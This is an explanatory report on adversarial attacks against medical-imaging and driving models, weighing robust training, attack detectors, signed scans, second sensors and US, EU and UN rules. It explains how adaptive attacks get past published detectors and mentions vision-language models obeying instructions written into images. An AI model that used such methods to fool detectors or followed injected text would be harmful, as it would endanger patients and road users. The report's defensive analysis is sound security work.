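### When a more robust model pays off

Raff and colleagues turn the economic objection into a formula. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which developers have trained to resist adversarial examples at the price of some accuracy on normal inputs. A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy the robust model gives up, and p is the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ, and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. The expected costs per prediction are

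ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A)·cₙ + p·cₐ

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z)·cₙ + p(1 − A + z)·cₐ.

The first line assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. The second assumes that the robust model errs on attacked inputs only as often as on others. Both assumptions favour the robust model. Setting the two costs equal and solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting:

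z = p·A·cₐ / [(1 − p)·cₙ + p·cₐ].

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to z = p·A. In the paper's example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. If robust training lowers accuracy by more than 0.95 percentage points, the developer would do better to accept the attacks. Robust training can also take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, so it must bring a larger benefit to be worthwhile. Raff and colleagues therefore advise most companies against it.

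They concede that unequal costs can reverse the result. For example, a bank that lends to the wrong person by mistake may get the money back, whereas an attacker will already have moved it abroad. The next table applies the formula to a model with 95% accuracy and gives the acceptable loss in percentage points.

| Share of predictions that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
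|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

The 47.7 in the corner of the table would justify a model that is wrong more often than right, which only means that the owner should switch off the ordinary model. The rest of the table shows how much the advice depends on two numbers that nobody has measured for medical imaging. A tumour missed because of an attack harms the patient as much as one missed by accident, so it is fair to treat the two errors as equally harmful for a single diagnosis, but not for an insurer facing a fraudster who picks the most expensive procedures.

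Raff and colleagues also rate how realistic each type of attack is against an average company. They call white-box evasion impractical, poisoning unrealistic, and evasion with partial or no knowledge of the model realistic. They acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement and that a particular organisation may face a different risk.

### Replies to the sceptics

The evidence on simple methods comes from offenders for whom those methods worked. They can rely on blurring a logo as long as blurred logos get through. If defenders block blurred logos, the difficulty of the next method matters, and that difficulty can fall quickly once somebody packages the method as a product. Offenders who use live face-swapping software did not have to invent it, because they could rent it. The head of AI at Sophos said that the expensive part of an adversarial attack is engineering a tool that produces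 varied attacks without obvious traces, rather than the optimisation, but such a tool has to be built only once.

Phishing is also an imperfect guide to medical fraud. A phisher is an outsider attacking a product he has never seen, while a dishonest doctor or trial company would supply the images as a normal part of the job and might learn from every accepted or rejected claim. Bortsova and colleagues stress that such attackers are already inside the healthcare system.

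The low success rates that Raff and colleagues cite for attackers with incomplete knowledge do not hold everywhere. The pretrained retinal models failed completely against an attacker who did not have their weights. Raff and colleagues themselves note that developers start from ImageNet so often that outsiders can guess part of a network's make-up.

These replies show that an optimised attack on a diagnostic model is possible and could become worthwhile, but not that such attacks are common or imminent. At present, an outsider who wants money from a hospital has easier options, and a radiologist's reading prevents much of what a perturbation could achieve. Fraud by someone who supplies the images is the most plausible attack, and it will become more likely if insurers or regulators let models decide without a second reading.

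### Missing cases and missing records

Raff and colleagues looked for real-world attacks mainly in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and selected eight prominent cases. They list attacks on spam filters, malware detection, translation, speaker verification, internet search and face recognition, but none on a medical image. The medical papers by Finlayson, Ma, Bortsova and their colleagues also report no confirmed malicious alteration of a patient's scan or a clinical imaging model, and they present their fraud cases as possibilities. None of these researchers searched hospital incident records systematically, so their papers cannot rule out such attacks.

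How much the silence is worth depends on the chance that an attack would come to light. If each attack has an independent chance d of discovery, the probability that n attacks all go unnoticed is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

If d is 50%, the chance that five attacks would all stay hidden is only 3%, but if d is 1%, the chance that fifty would all stay hidden is 61%. Both values are invented, but d is probably closer to 1% for some attacks on hospitals without integrity checks. If nobody stored a fingerprint of the original file when the scanner produced it, an investigator has nothing to compare the altered scan with. Even an investigator who suspects an attack may be unable to prove it. Apruzzese and colleagues found it extremely difficult to tell whether a suspicious phishing page came from a gradient calculation or a lucky guess, and remarked that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

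How strongly a lack of documented cases suggests that attacks are rare depends on the attacker's motive. An extortionist has to tell the hospital what he has done, so a lack of extortion cases is some evidence that they are rare, although a victim may pay and keep quiet. Billing fraud leaves claims that an insurer can check for unusual patterns. When a trial company or an insurer alters images in its own favour, there is no angry victim and little reason for anyone to investigate.

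Hospitals could measure some of this instead of guessing. Raff and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of a model's predictions against careful expert labels, which gives an upper bound on the attack rate p. If 300 randomly chosen predictions are all free of attacks, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 predictions. Expert labels would expose a perturbation that changed a clear diagnosis, but to find forgeries, the hospital would also need the original file from the scanner.

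## Which safeguards work against which attacks

Hospitals, carmakers and software developers can make a model harder to mislead, screen its inputs, check where a file came from, or limit what happens after a wrong answer. In the table, "yes" means the safeguard stops or exposes the attack if used properly, and "partly" means it makes the attack harder or less harmful. A dash marks pairings that rarely arise.

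| Safeguard | Perturbed image file | Forged scan | Altered road scene | Poisoned training | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Attack detector | Partly, until the attacker adapts | Unproven | Unproven | No | Unproven |
| Digital signature at capture | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if added to the file later |
| Second sensor or map | – | – | Partly | No | Partly |
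| Consistency over time | – | – | Brief changes only | No | Brief signs only |
| Limits on what the model may do | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |

None of these protects the patients whose scans trained the model. That is the purpose of differential privacy, which does not prevent wrong diagnoses.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after someone has changed each image in the most harmful way allowed:

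min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of images, a program first searches, usually with PGD, for the perturbation δ that raises the loss L most. It then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered images. E is the average over the training set. The search has to start again for every batch because each update changes the weights. With ten PGD steps, each weight update needs ten extra gradient calculations.

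For a small ε, the inner maximum is roughly

L(θ, x, y) + ε · ‖∇ₓ L‖₁,

where the last term adds up the gradient's absolute values over all pixels. Adversarial training therefore penalises a model whose output depends slightly on very many pixels. In the linear example, the attacker's shift was ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a model with a smaller sum is harder to shift. But some of the faint patterns that it stops using are real signs of disease, which is how Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, explain why such models often read unaltered scans less well.

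Adversarial training does not help against a forged tumour, because the model correctly detects what the image shows. It does not remove a backdoor either, because the developer unknowingly trains the model on the attacker's false labels. A developer can train on patches instead of faint perturbations, but has to guess which patches an attacker will use.

### Gains and costs on three kinds of scan

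*Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) tested three defences for networks trained to recognise malignant lesions on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI: adversarial training, a separate network that detects attacked images, and the two together. Each test set contained every clean image and an attacked copy of it, with each pixel changed by at most 0.004. The table gives accuracy.

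| Scan | Clean images, original model | Mixed set, original model | Mixed set, adversarial training | Mixed set, detector | Mixed set, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 50.6% | 75.8% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.4% | 70.4% |
| MRI | 92.4% | 50.0% | 87.9% | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The detector columns are scored differently from the others. Joel and colleagues removed the images that the detector flagged and scored the model on the rest, counting clean images removed by mistake as errors. Attacked images that the detector caught do not affect the score. The 76.4% for mammography therefore means that the model read clean mammograms as well as before. Patients whose images were removed would still need a diagnosis.

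This rule lets us calculate how much accuracy adversarial training lost on clean images. The detector classified every mammogram correctly, so only the clean ones remained, and the adversarially trained model's accuracy on them was 70.4%, six points below the original model's. Its accuracy on attacked mammograms must then be about 63%, compared with 24% for the original. On CT, where the detector was right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives about 78% on clean scans and 74% on attacked ones, so adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on clean CT scans. The MRI detector made too many errors for this calculation, but if the attack did not improve accuracy, the loss on clean MRI scans was at most 4.5 points.

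The gains may be overstated, because the researchers apparently tested every model on the same attacked images, which were computed against the original model. An attacker with the retrained model's weights could compute new perturbations and would probably do more damage.

*Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) reports that adversarial training cut attack success rates by 58%, which would turn a rate of 90% into 38%, and took 1.8 times as long as ordinary training. A combination of defences blocked 72% of adversarial inputs. The paper says this preserved 89% of the original accuracy, "just a 3% drop", but these figures contradict each other unless accuracy fell from 92% to 89%. Pal and colleagues also found that adversarial training made their chest X-ray models substantially more robust to images from their diffusion attack, and more so when adversarial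 examples made up a larger share of the training data.

### Separate settings for clean and attacked images

Han and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by changing batch normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range:

x̂ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here x is a value inside the network, μ and σ are the average and spread of such values over a batch of images, and γ and β are learned numbers. A network with dual batch normalisation has one set of μ, σ, γ and β for clean images and another for attacked ones. It uses the same weights for both everywhere else.

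The researchers tested this on CT images of lung tumours, knee MRI and 191,027 chest X-rays. Adversarial training with a single set of values clearly lowered the AUROC on CT and MRI, where data were limited, and lowered it less on the large X-ray collection. With two sets, they found no significant difference from ordinary training, despite the title's claim of better diagnostic performance. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the models with two sets did slightly worse than ordinary ones at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse.

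The improvement was in the explanations. Six radiologists rated saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the loss, from 0 (useless) to 5 (clearly pointing to the disease). On X-rays, the average rating rose from 0.57 with ordinary training to 2.69 with the dual version. A score of 3 means a definite but partial match, so even the better maps were a doubtful guide to the disease.

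The dual version has a serious drawback as a defence, because the network can use only one set of values at a time. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the consequences on small everyday photographs altered by up to eight brightness steps. AutoAttack, in the table, is a set of strong attacks that researchers use as a standard test.

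| Values used in the test | Clean images | PGD, ten steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean set | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial set | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| One shared set | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |

The network is accurate but has almost no protection with the clean set, while the adversarial set makes it more robust but lowers its accuracy on clean images by 12 points. To get both benefits, a hospital would have to know which scans an attacker had altered so it could choose the right set for each. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) makes the same objection to earlier methods of this kind. The loss of accuracy may differ on medical images, but Han and colleagues' finding of equal accuracy on clean scans does not show that one setting is both accurate and robust.

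### Detectors and attackers who know them

The last row of that table also shows how much a result depends on the test. The network with one shared set seems about half robust under PGD and nearly defenceless under AutoAttack. Detectors have the same problem, because an attacker who knows that a hospital uses one can design the perturbation to deceive the detector as well as the diagnostic model. He looks for the δ that maximises

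L(θ, x + δ, y) − c · D(x + δ).

D is the detector's measure of how suspicious an image looks, and c sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding an alarm.

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit, Mirsky and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to five published defences. The researchers rebuilt each one, confirmed that it gave some protection against the original attack, and then adapted the attack. The table gives accuracy.

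| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, with defence | Adapted attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM, a detector | Chest X-ray | 95.2% | 0% | 90.4% | 4.0% |
| Ensemble of networks | Lung CT | 84.7% | 0% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Built-in noise remover | Chest X-ray | 85.5% | 30.1% | 43.2% | 3.0% |
| RBF layers | Chest X-ray | 84.6% | 62.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% |
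| GMM, detector and adversarial training | Chest X-ray | 79.5% | 0% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM, detector and adversarial training | Retinal scan | 99.0% | 0% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

MGM learns which values normally occur in the network's last hidden layer and flags images that produce unusual values. Researchers used the squared distance between an image's values and the average for clean images to find perturbations that caused a wrong diagnosis while the internal values looked ordinary.

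The ensemble averages the answers of several networks, which had also been trained on adversarial examples. The attack computed a one-step perturbation for each network and added the average of these perturbations to the image, which reduced accuracy to zero.

The attackers trained substitute models with the same noise remover and reduced the target's accuracy to 3% without using its weights.

The results for the ensemble and the RBF layers (extra layers meant to resist perturbations) are weaker evidence about the published defences, because Levy and colleagues used different network designs for both after the published ones performed poorly on their data. The RBF layers also made the X-ray model perform worse under the original attack, which suggests that this version was a poor defence from the start. The general result does not depend on these rows.

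The radiology attack detector in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) has not been tested this way. It runs the diagnostic model on an image, then adds weak random noise and runs the model again, repeating this step eight times. It raises an alarm if the output typically shifts by more than two standard deviations of the shift seen in clean images. The idea is that noise disrupts an adversarial perturbation but barely affects a clean scan.

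The detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones, averaged over three networks, three kinds of image and four attacks. The 99.8% in the abstract is the best of these 36 combinations. The averages leave out attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. In a separate test on chest X-rays that included failed attacks and uncertain cases, the detector caught 86.1%, though some of the images it missed were failed attacks.

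The attacks were also unusually easy to undo. Each one stopped as soon as the model changed its answer, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where a little noise may push it back. A real attacker could continue until the model was confident in the wrong answer, as Finlayson and colleagues did. Most of the adversarial electrocardiograms still misled the network after the researchers added noise.

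Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska nevertheless claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack on their detector, because noise destroys information. The method behind the 3D-printed turtle undercuts this argument because it optimises a pattern over many random changes, including noise. Ghosh and colleagues likewise report that their attack on medical chatbots still worked after two common treatments of the input, one of them random noise. The October figures therefore apply to attackers who do not know about the detector. The two researchers concede that the detector would work less well against patches. They expect people to notice patches on a radiological image, which helps only if someone looks at the image.

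### One real alarm in 1,050

Even a detector that no attacker has adapted to can be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose that it catches 95% of altered scans (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of clean ones (its specificity), and that one scan in 100,000 is altered. Among ten million scans:

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scans | 100 | 95 |
| Clean scans | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

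Of the 100,094 alarms, 95 are real, or about one in 1,050. A hospital that makes 100,000 scans a year would typically get about 1,000 false alarms, nearly three a day, and one real alarm. At the October detector's average rates, about one alarm in 3,170 would be real.

Staff who see hundreds of false alarms in a row will probably stop taking them seriously. Withholding every flagged scan would also be dangerous, because nearly all of them are genuine and a delayed diagnosis can harm a patient. An alarm can sensibly trigger only a quick check that takes few resources, such as an automatic comparison with the scanner's original file. For half of the alarms to be real at this attack rate, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 105,000 clean scans.

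The same detector is far more useful where attacks are more common. If an insurer already suspects a clinic and one in 100 of the clinic's images is altered, 49% of the images the detector flags are altered.

### Signing the scan at the scanner

Mirsky and his co-authors favor conventional security in several papers. *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and Mirsky, 2026) recommends securing hospital systems and signing images, and Mirsky's *The Integrity of Medical AI* argues that conventional security is a better approach than defensive algorithms.

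A digital signature starts with a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. If anyone changes one pixel from 100 to 101, the code is completely different. The scanner calculates the hash and encrypts it with a private key that only the scanner has, which produces the signature. A workstation decrypts the signature with the matching public key, calculates the hash of the file it received and compares the two. If they differ, someone has changed the file or its header since the scanner signed it. The DICOM standard has a field for signatures, and some scanners can produce them.

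The check would expose any change to the image, however small or realistic, including a perturbation of one brightness step, a tumour injected by CT-GAN or a sentence written into the margin. Knowing how the check works does not help an attacker who lacks the key.

An attacker can bypass image signatures by deleting them if a hospital's software accepts unsigned files, which it may do because older scanners can't sign. Programs that compress or anonymise images change the files legitimately, so they have to check the old signature and add a new one. Every workstation and diagnostic program must also check the signature before using the image.

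A digital signature proves only that a file has not changed since the device signed it. It does not reveal a patch on a camera lens, because the camera signs the image with the patch in it. An intruder who controls a scanner can have it sign a false scan. A signature on a training image doesn't show that its label is correct or that nobody put a trigger in front of the camera. Developers can also sign a model's weights, which would expose an altered copy on a download site but not a backdoor that was present before they signed.

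In an identity check, a camera that signed its own images would make it harder to replace the live feed with prepared video. But the attacker may own the phone and try to extract the signing key, or may point the camera at a screen playing the video.

Securing the network makes the files harder to reach. Encrypting traffic would have defeated the device that Mirsky's team planted beside a CT scanner. Thousands of DICOM servers are reachable from the internet, although Levy and colleagues call hospital image networks closed systems. Bortsova and colleagues cite a finding that imaging systems had the most security issues of all connected medical devices, mainly because of users' habits and outdated equipment. Signatures are valuable partly because they still work after an intruder enters the network, as long as the keys are safe.

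### Second sensors and consistency in vehicles

A car cannot verify a street sign by checking a digital signature, so it has to compare different sources of information. A projected pedestrian appears in the camera image but has no depth in the LiDAR data. False LiDAR points may form an obstacle where the camera shows an empty road.

How much a second sensor helps depends on how the car handles conflicting readings. Suppose an attacker can fool the camera 50% of the time and the LiDAR 20% of the time, whether hiding an object or faking one, and the two attacks succeed independently.

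| Rule | Attacker hides a real obstacle | Attacker invents a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 10% | 60% |
| Brake only if both report it | 60% | 10% |

Braking whenever any sensor detects an obstacle protects pedestrians, but it also makes it easier for an attacker to stop a car for no reason. If the car brakes only when the sensors agree, it stops needlessly less often, but an obstacle hidden from one sensor becomes more dangerous. A carmaker can reduce this conflict by having the car slow down when the sensors disagree and brake hard when they agree that there is an obstacle.

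A second sensor such as LiDAR may not help with painted signs, because it does not normally detect the number on a speed-limit sign. A car with a map of usual speed limits could have rejected the 85 mph reading from McAfee's taped sign. But maps go out of date, and roadworks can change a limit overnight.

Requiring an object to appear in several consecutive frames protects against brief attacks. At 20 frames a second, a stop sign that flashes on a billboard for a fifth of a second appears in four frames, so a car that requires ten in a row will ignore it. The requirement delays the response by half a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. That delay may be acceptable for a sign but not for a child who runs into the road. The check does little against a sticker, which stays in place for all ten frames.

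The tests on four production cars suggest that complete systems resist stickers better than research models do. The tests did not isolate the effect of a second sensor or a map, so the arguments for these safeguards rest mainly on how the attacks work.

### Limits on what a vision-language model may do

Telling a model to behave ethically made a clear difference for only one of the four chatbots in the cancer study, and no tested prompt reliably made a model distinguish commands in an image from the rest of its content. It is safer to design a system on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey text it should ignore, and to limit the consequences when it does.

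In a hospital, the model could draft a report but have no permission to sign it, change the patient's record or order treatment. Software could also cover the margins of a scan before the model sees it and take the patient's details from the signed header. Covering the margins would remove an instruction written there, but not one written across the lesion. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the draft would catch a tumour that the model left out because of such an instruction, but not a tumour forged in the scan itself.

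The safest limit for vehicles is to let a written sign slow or stop the car, but not cancel a warning from another sensor. Under this rule, a "proceed" sign could not make the robot car in the CHAI experiment drive into the vehicle in front of it if another sensor had detected that vehicle. People could still use signs to stop the car, as the protesters in San Francisco did with cones. Neither the medical studies nor CHAI measured how well such limits work.

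### AI agents as security auditors

Testing a model against these attacks takes expertise that many hospitals lack. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, a July 2026 study, examined whether AI agents could do the testing. Each agent received a trained model, patient data and instructions that outlined each program in plain steps (pseudocode). It had at most 40 commands to write working code, run four tests and submit a report.

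The tests measured resistance to a one-step gradient attack (s₁), resistance to membership inference (s₂), the match between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes (s₃), and how far patients' data lay from the decision boundary (s₄). The agent then combined them:

score = 100 × (0.35 s₁ + 0.25 s₂ + 0.20 s₃ + 0.20 s₄).

Three agents completed 18 runs each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 came close enough to the reference values to earn full marks every time. GPT-4o did so in 11 runs. In five others it submitted no file, in one it submitted an empty file, and in one it measured the four parts correctly but added them up to 34.84 instead of 56.84. All 54 runs cost about $47 in total.

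The agents correctly measured some severe weaknesses. On an undefended breast cancer model, the gradient attack lowered the AUROC by 0.996, almost completely reversing the ranking of patients. But the agents had instructions on what to look for, so the study shows that they can carry out a known audit and does not show whether they can discover an unfamiliar fault.

The audit did not cover poisoning or model theft. The models it tested were small and worked on tables of numbers, such as blood pressure and age, and the attack code would need changes before it could test a network that reads scans. Two models with adversarial training scored a perfect 1.0 for resistance to the gradient attack, but this may be only because the attack was weak. The agents computed the attack on a simple substitute model, so it may have changed the inputs in the wrong direction for the more complex target.

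The combined score can also hide a dangerous result. A second breast cancer model scored 0.521 on the gradient test. That score is one minus the fall in AUROC, so the attack had reduced a nearly perfect model to about the level of guessing. The model's overall score was still 71.21, which the framework classes as conditionally acceptable. A model with no resistance to the gradient attack could reach 65, the lowest score in that class, with perfect results on the other three tests. A hospital that uses such an audit should set a minimum score for each test and repeat the gradient test with a stronger attack.

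## What medical and vehicle regulators require

American and European law require the manufacturer of a diagnostic model to assess the risk of attack, take suitable measures and repair faults after the sale. A reviewer judges whether the manufacturer has done enough. Neither American nor European law sets a minimum score for attack tests, but a hospital can demand one for each test before it buys a model.

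A hypothetical program reads chest X-rays as they leave the scanner and moves cases of suspected collapsed lung to the top of the radiologist's list. It receives the images over the hospital network, and its maker wants to sell it in the United States and the European Union.

### Binding law and advice in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to clear the triage tool before the maker can sell it. The maker would normally use the 510(k) procedure, in which it shows that the tool is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market.

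The binding security rules are in section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in force since March 2023. They apply to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the agency's advice to manufacturers, treats even a USB port as an ability to connect, so the triage tool qualifies. Its maker has to

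1. submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale, including a procedure for disclosing them;
2. maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" of security, and release patches regularly, or as soon as possible for critical faults;
3. list the tool's software components, including open-source ones.

Breaking the second duty is a prohibited act. *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, also links the FDA's security requirements to the False Claims Act, which lets the government pursue companies that obtain public money by deception.

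Section 524B does not name any attack on machine-learning models, and its requirements are better suited to ordinary software faults. A patch can permanently close an open network port, but retraining a model only makes adversarial examples harder to find. The required component list covers software, but the section doesn't mention training images or downloaded weights, either of which could contain a backdoor.

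Most of the FDA's February 2026 guidance consists of recommendations, marked by the word "should", but the agency can refuse clearance if the security evidence is inadequate. In one of its examples, alarm software for a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the maker cannot supply adequate data, the FDA would probably refuse to treat the software as equivalent to the older product it is compared with.

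The FDA recommends testing each security requirement, scanning for known vulnerabilities and hiring testers to try to break in. It also recommends fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or otherwise fails. Fuzz testing would seldom find an adversarial example, because random changes to an input usually change a model's score very little. The FDA's list of tests does not mention adversarial examples, though its entries for "robustness" and "unexpected inputs" could include them.

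In its guidance, the FDA asks for less security documentation when a change to a device is unlikely to affect cybersecurity, such as an algorithm change that leaves the software's structure and connections alone. Read literally, this could include retraining the triage model on new X-rays. If some of those images were poisoned, they could plant a backdoor, and the corrupted model could get through with less scrutiny. The FDA adds that it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, but that doesn't cover a backdoor nobody has discovered.

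### The unfinished guidance on AI devices

The FDA names the attacks on models in a separate draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which is marked "Not for implementation" on its title page. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists the threats in the draft as data poisoning, model inversion and theft, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. Overfitting and drift also happen without an attacker, but the draft includes them because an attacker can exploit overfitting, for instance to infer who was in the training set, and can cause drift by manipulating the data.

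The list applies to marketing submissions for cyber devices, according to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*. A final version of the guidance would still be advice, but the triage tool's maker would learn from it which attacks the FDA expects to read about when it judges "reasonable assurance". Until then, the maker can use AAMI CR515, a 2025 consensus report on threat modelling for machine-learning devices, which Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes as detailed.

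The draft was not final in October 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the second-priority list, for documents the agency finishes if resources permit. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the draft moved to the top list for fiscal 2027, along with a plan to draft advice on generative AI. The seven threats do not include prompt injection, which matters most for models that write reports. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks.

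### Article 15 of the European AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts attacks on models into binding law. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to

- poisoning of the training data or of pretrained components;
- adversarial examples;
- confidentiality attacks, such as those that recover training images;
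- flaws in the model.

The article names pretrained components, so it covers the downloaded network that section 524B does not mention. However, its general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties". A doctor who puts an adversarial patch on his own camera lens is an authorised user, so it is unclear whether that duty covers him, although the list of measures is not limited to outsiders. The uncertainty matters because fraud by people who supply the images is the most plausible attack on a diagnostic model.

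None of this applies to the triage tool yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as remote face identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The triage tool belongs to the second group because it is a medical device that an independent assessor, called a notified body, must check. The list of uses also includes triage of emergency patients, so a version sold for emergency departments might face the earlier date. The duties generally will not apply to a tool already on the market when they begin, unless its design later changes significantly. The list excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so Article 15 will not apply to a bank's ordinary face check, the kind of system that criminals have attacked most often.

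Until 2028, the tool's manufacturer must comply only with the Medical Device Regulation. The regulation requires software development to follow the state of the art, including in information security, and requires the manufacturer to state which network and security measures the software needs. It doesn't mention adversarial examples. Once the AI Act's duties begin, the same notified body will check compliance with both laws, and the manufacturer can combine the paperwork. In December 2025, however, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into the part of the Act that leaves the regulation of products to sector-specific law. Article 15 of the Act would then no longer apply directly to the tool.

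Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a maker can test. *prEN 18282*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, repeats Article 15's list of attacks in its scope. A maker that follows a standard officially adopted under the Act can presume it meets the corresponding duty, but a draft gives no such protection.

### From the maker's tests to an incident report

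Before applying in both markets, a careful maker would test the triage tool for ordinary software faults, as the FDA advises. It would also run white-box and transfer attacks on the model, report the size of the perturbation and what the attacker knew, and record where the training images and starting weights came from. Only the tests for software faults have detailed official instructions.

The FDA also wants makers to plan for the "least secure expected network configuration", so the maker of the triage tool can't assume that the hospital encrypts its scans. The maker should tell the hospital which network ports the tool uses, how to configure it securely, where it stores its logs and when security updates will end.

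The hospital must secure everything around the tool. American health-privacy rules require it to control access to patient data and protect the data from improper alteration. It may use an alternative to encryption if it documents why the alternative is reasonable. In Europe, the NIS 2 directive requires larger hospitals to manage the risks to their networks. From 2028, the AI Act will require hospitals to follow the tool's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

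Suppose an intruder alters an X-ray, the tool leaves a collapsed lung at the bottom of the list, and the patient suffers serious harm. The table gives the main reporting duties under device law and European network-security law.

| Who reports | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | To the FDA within 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public | To the national device authority within 15 days, ten for a death or unexpected serious decline, two for a serious threat to public health |
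| Hospital | Serious injuries to the maker, deaths to the maker and the FDA, within ten working days | Significant cyber incidents to the national cybersecurity authority, with a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 |

The AI Act has its own reporting duty, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires reports of injuries.

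These duties depend on someone connecting the harm to the tool. If the intruder used a faint perturbation, the collapsed lung is still visible on the X-ray, and the hospital can see that the tool missed it. The hospital will probably report an ordinary error, because nothing in the missed diagnosis suggests an attack. If the intruder forged a healthy lung, the tool correctly read the image it received. The maker could then argue that its device did not malfunction, and the only report would be the hospital's report of a break-in, if it discovered one. Incident databases may therefore record some attacks as errors and miss others altogether.

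### Altered signs and hacked computers

The AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The main security rule is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its security management system and must assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them and test whether its measures work. It must also report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, to the approval authority at least once a year.

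An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most concern computers and communications, but a few entries concern sensors.

| Attack | Treatment in Regulation 155 |
|---|---|
| Break-in through the car's data connection | Named |
| False satellite-navigation signals | Named |
| Laser aimed at a LiDAR sensor | Fits an entry on interference with sensors |
| Sticker on a road sign | Not named |

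The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from threats to their electrical or electronic components. The annex supports reading this to include a sticker on a road sign, since it gives the example of someone using a magnet to deceive a gearbox sensor. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without touching any software, much as the sticker changes what the camera records. A narrower reading, with less support, would exclude the sticker because the camera and computer keep working normally. The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk" beyond those listed. An approval authority could therefore ask how a car copes with altered signs, but the regulation does not require it to test the car with one.

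The United States does not apply Regulation 155. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. The road-safety agency, NHTSA, offers only voluntary cybersecurity advice. The agency does require companies to report certain crashes of cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance, whatever the cause.

### Why none of the rules gives a number

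None of these texts sets a minimum accuracy for a model under attack. The AI Act comes closest. Article 9 requires makers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the maker chooses the thresholds. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the maker has tested. If the triage tool's AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.60 after a change of one brightness step per pixel, its maker will have to consider and describe the weakness, but no rule sets the lowest acceptable AUROC.

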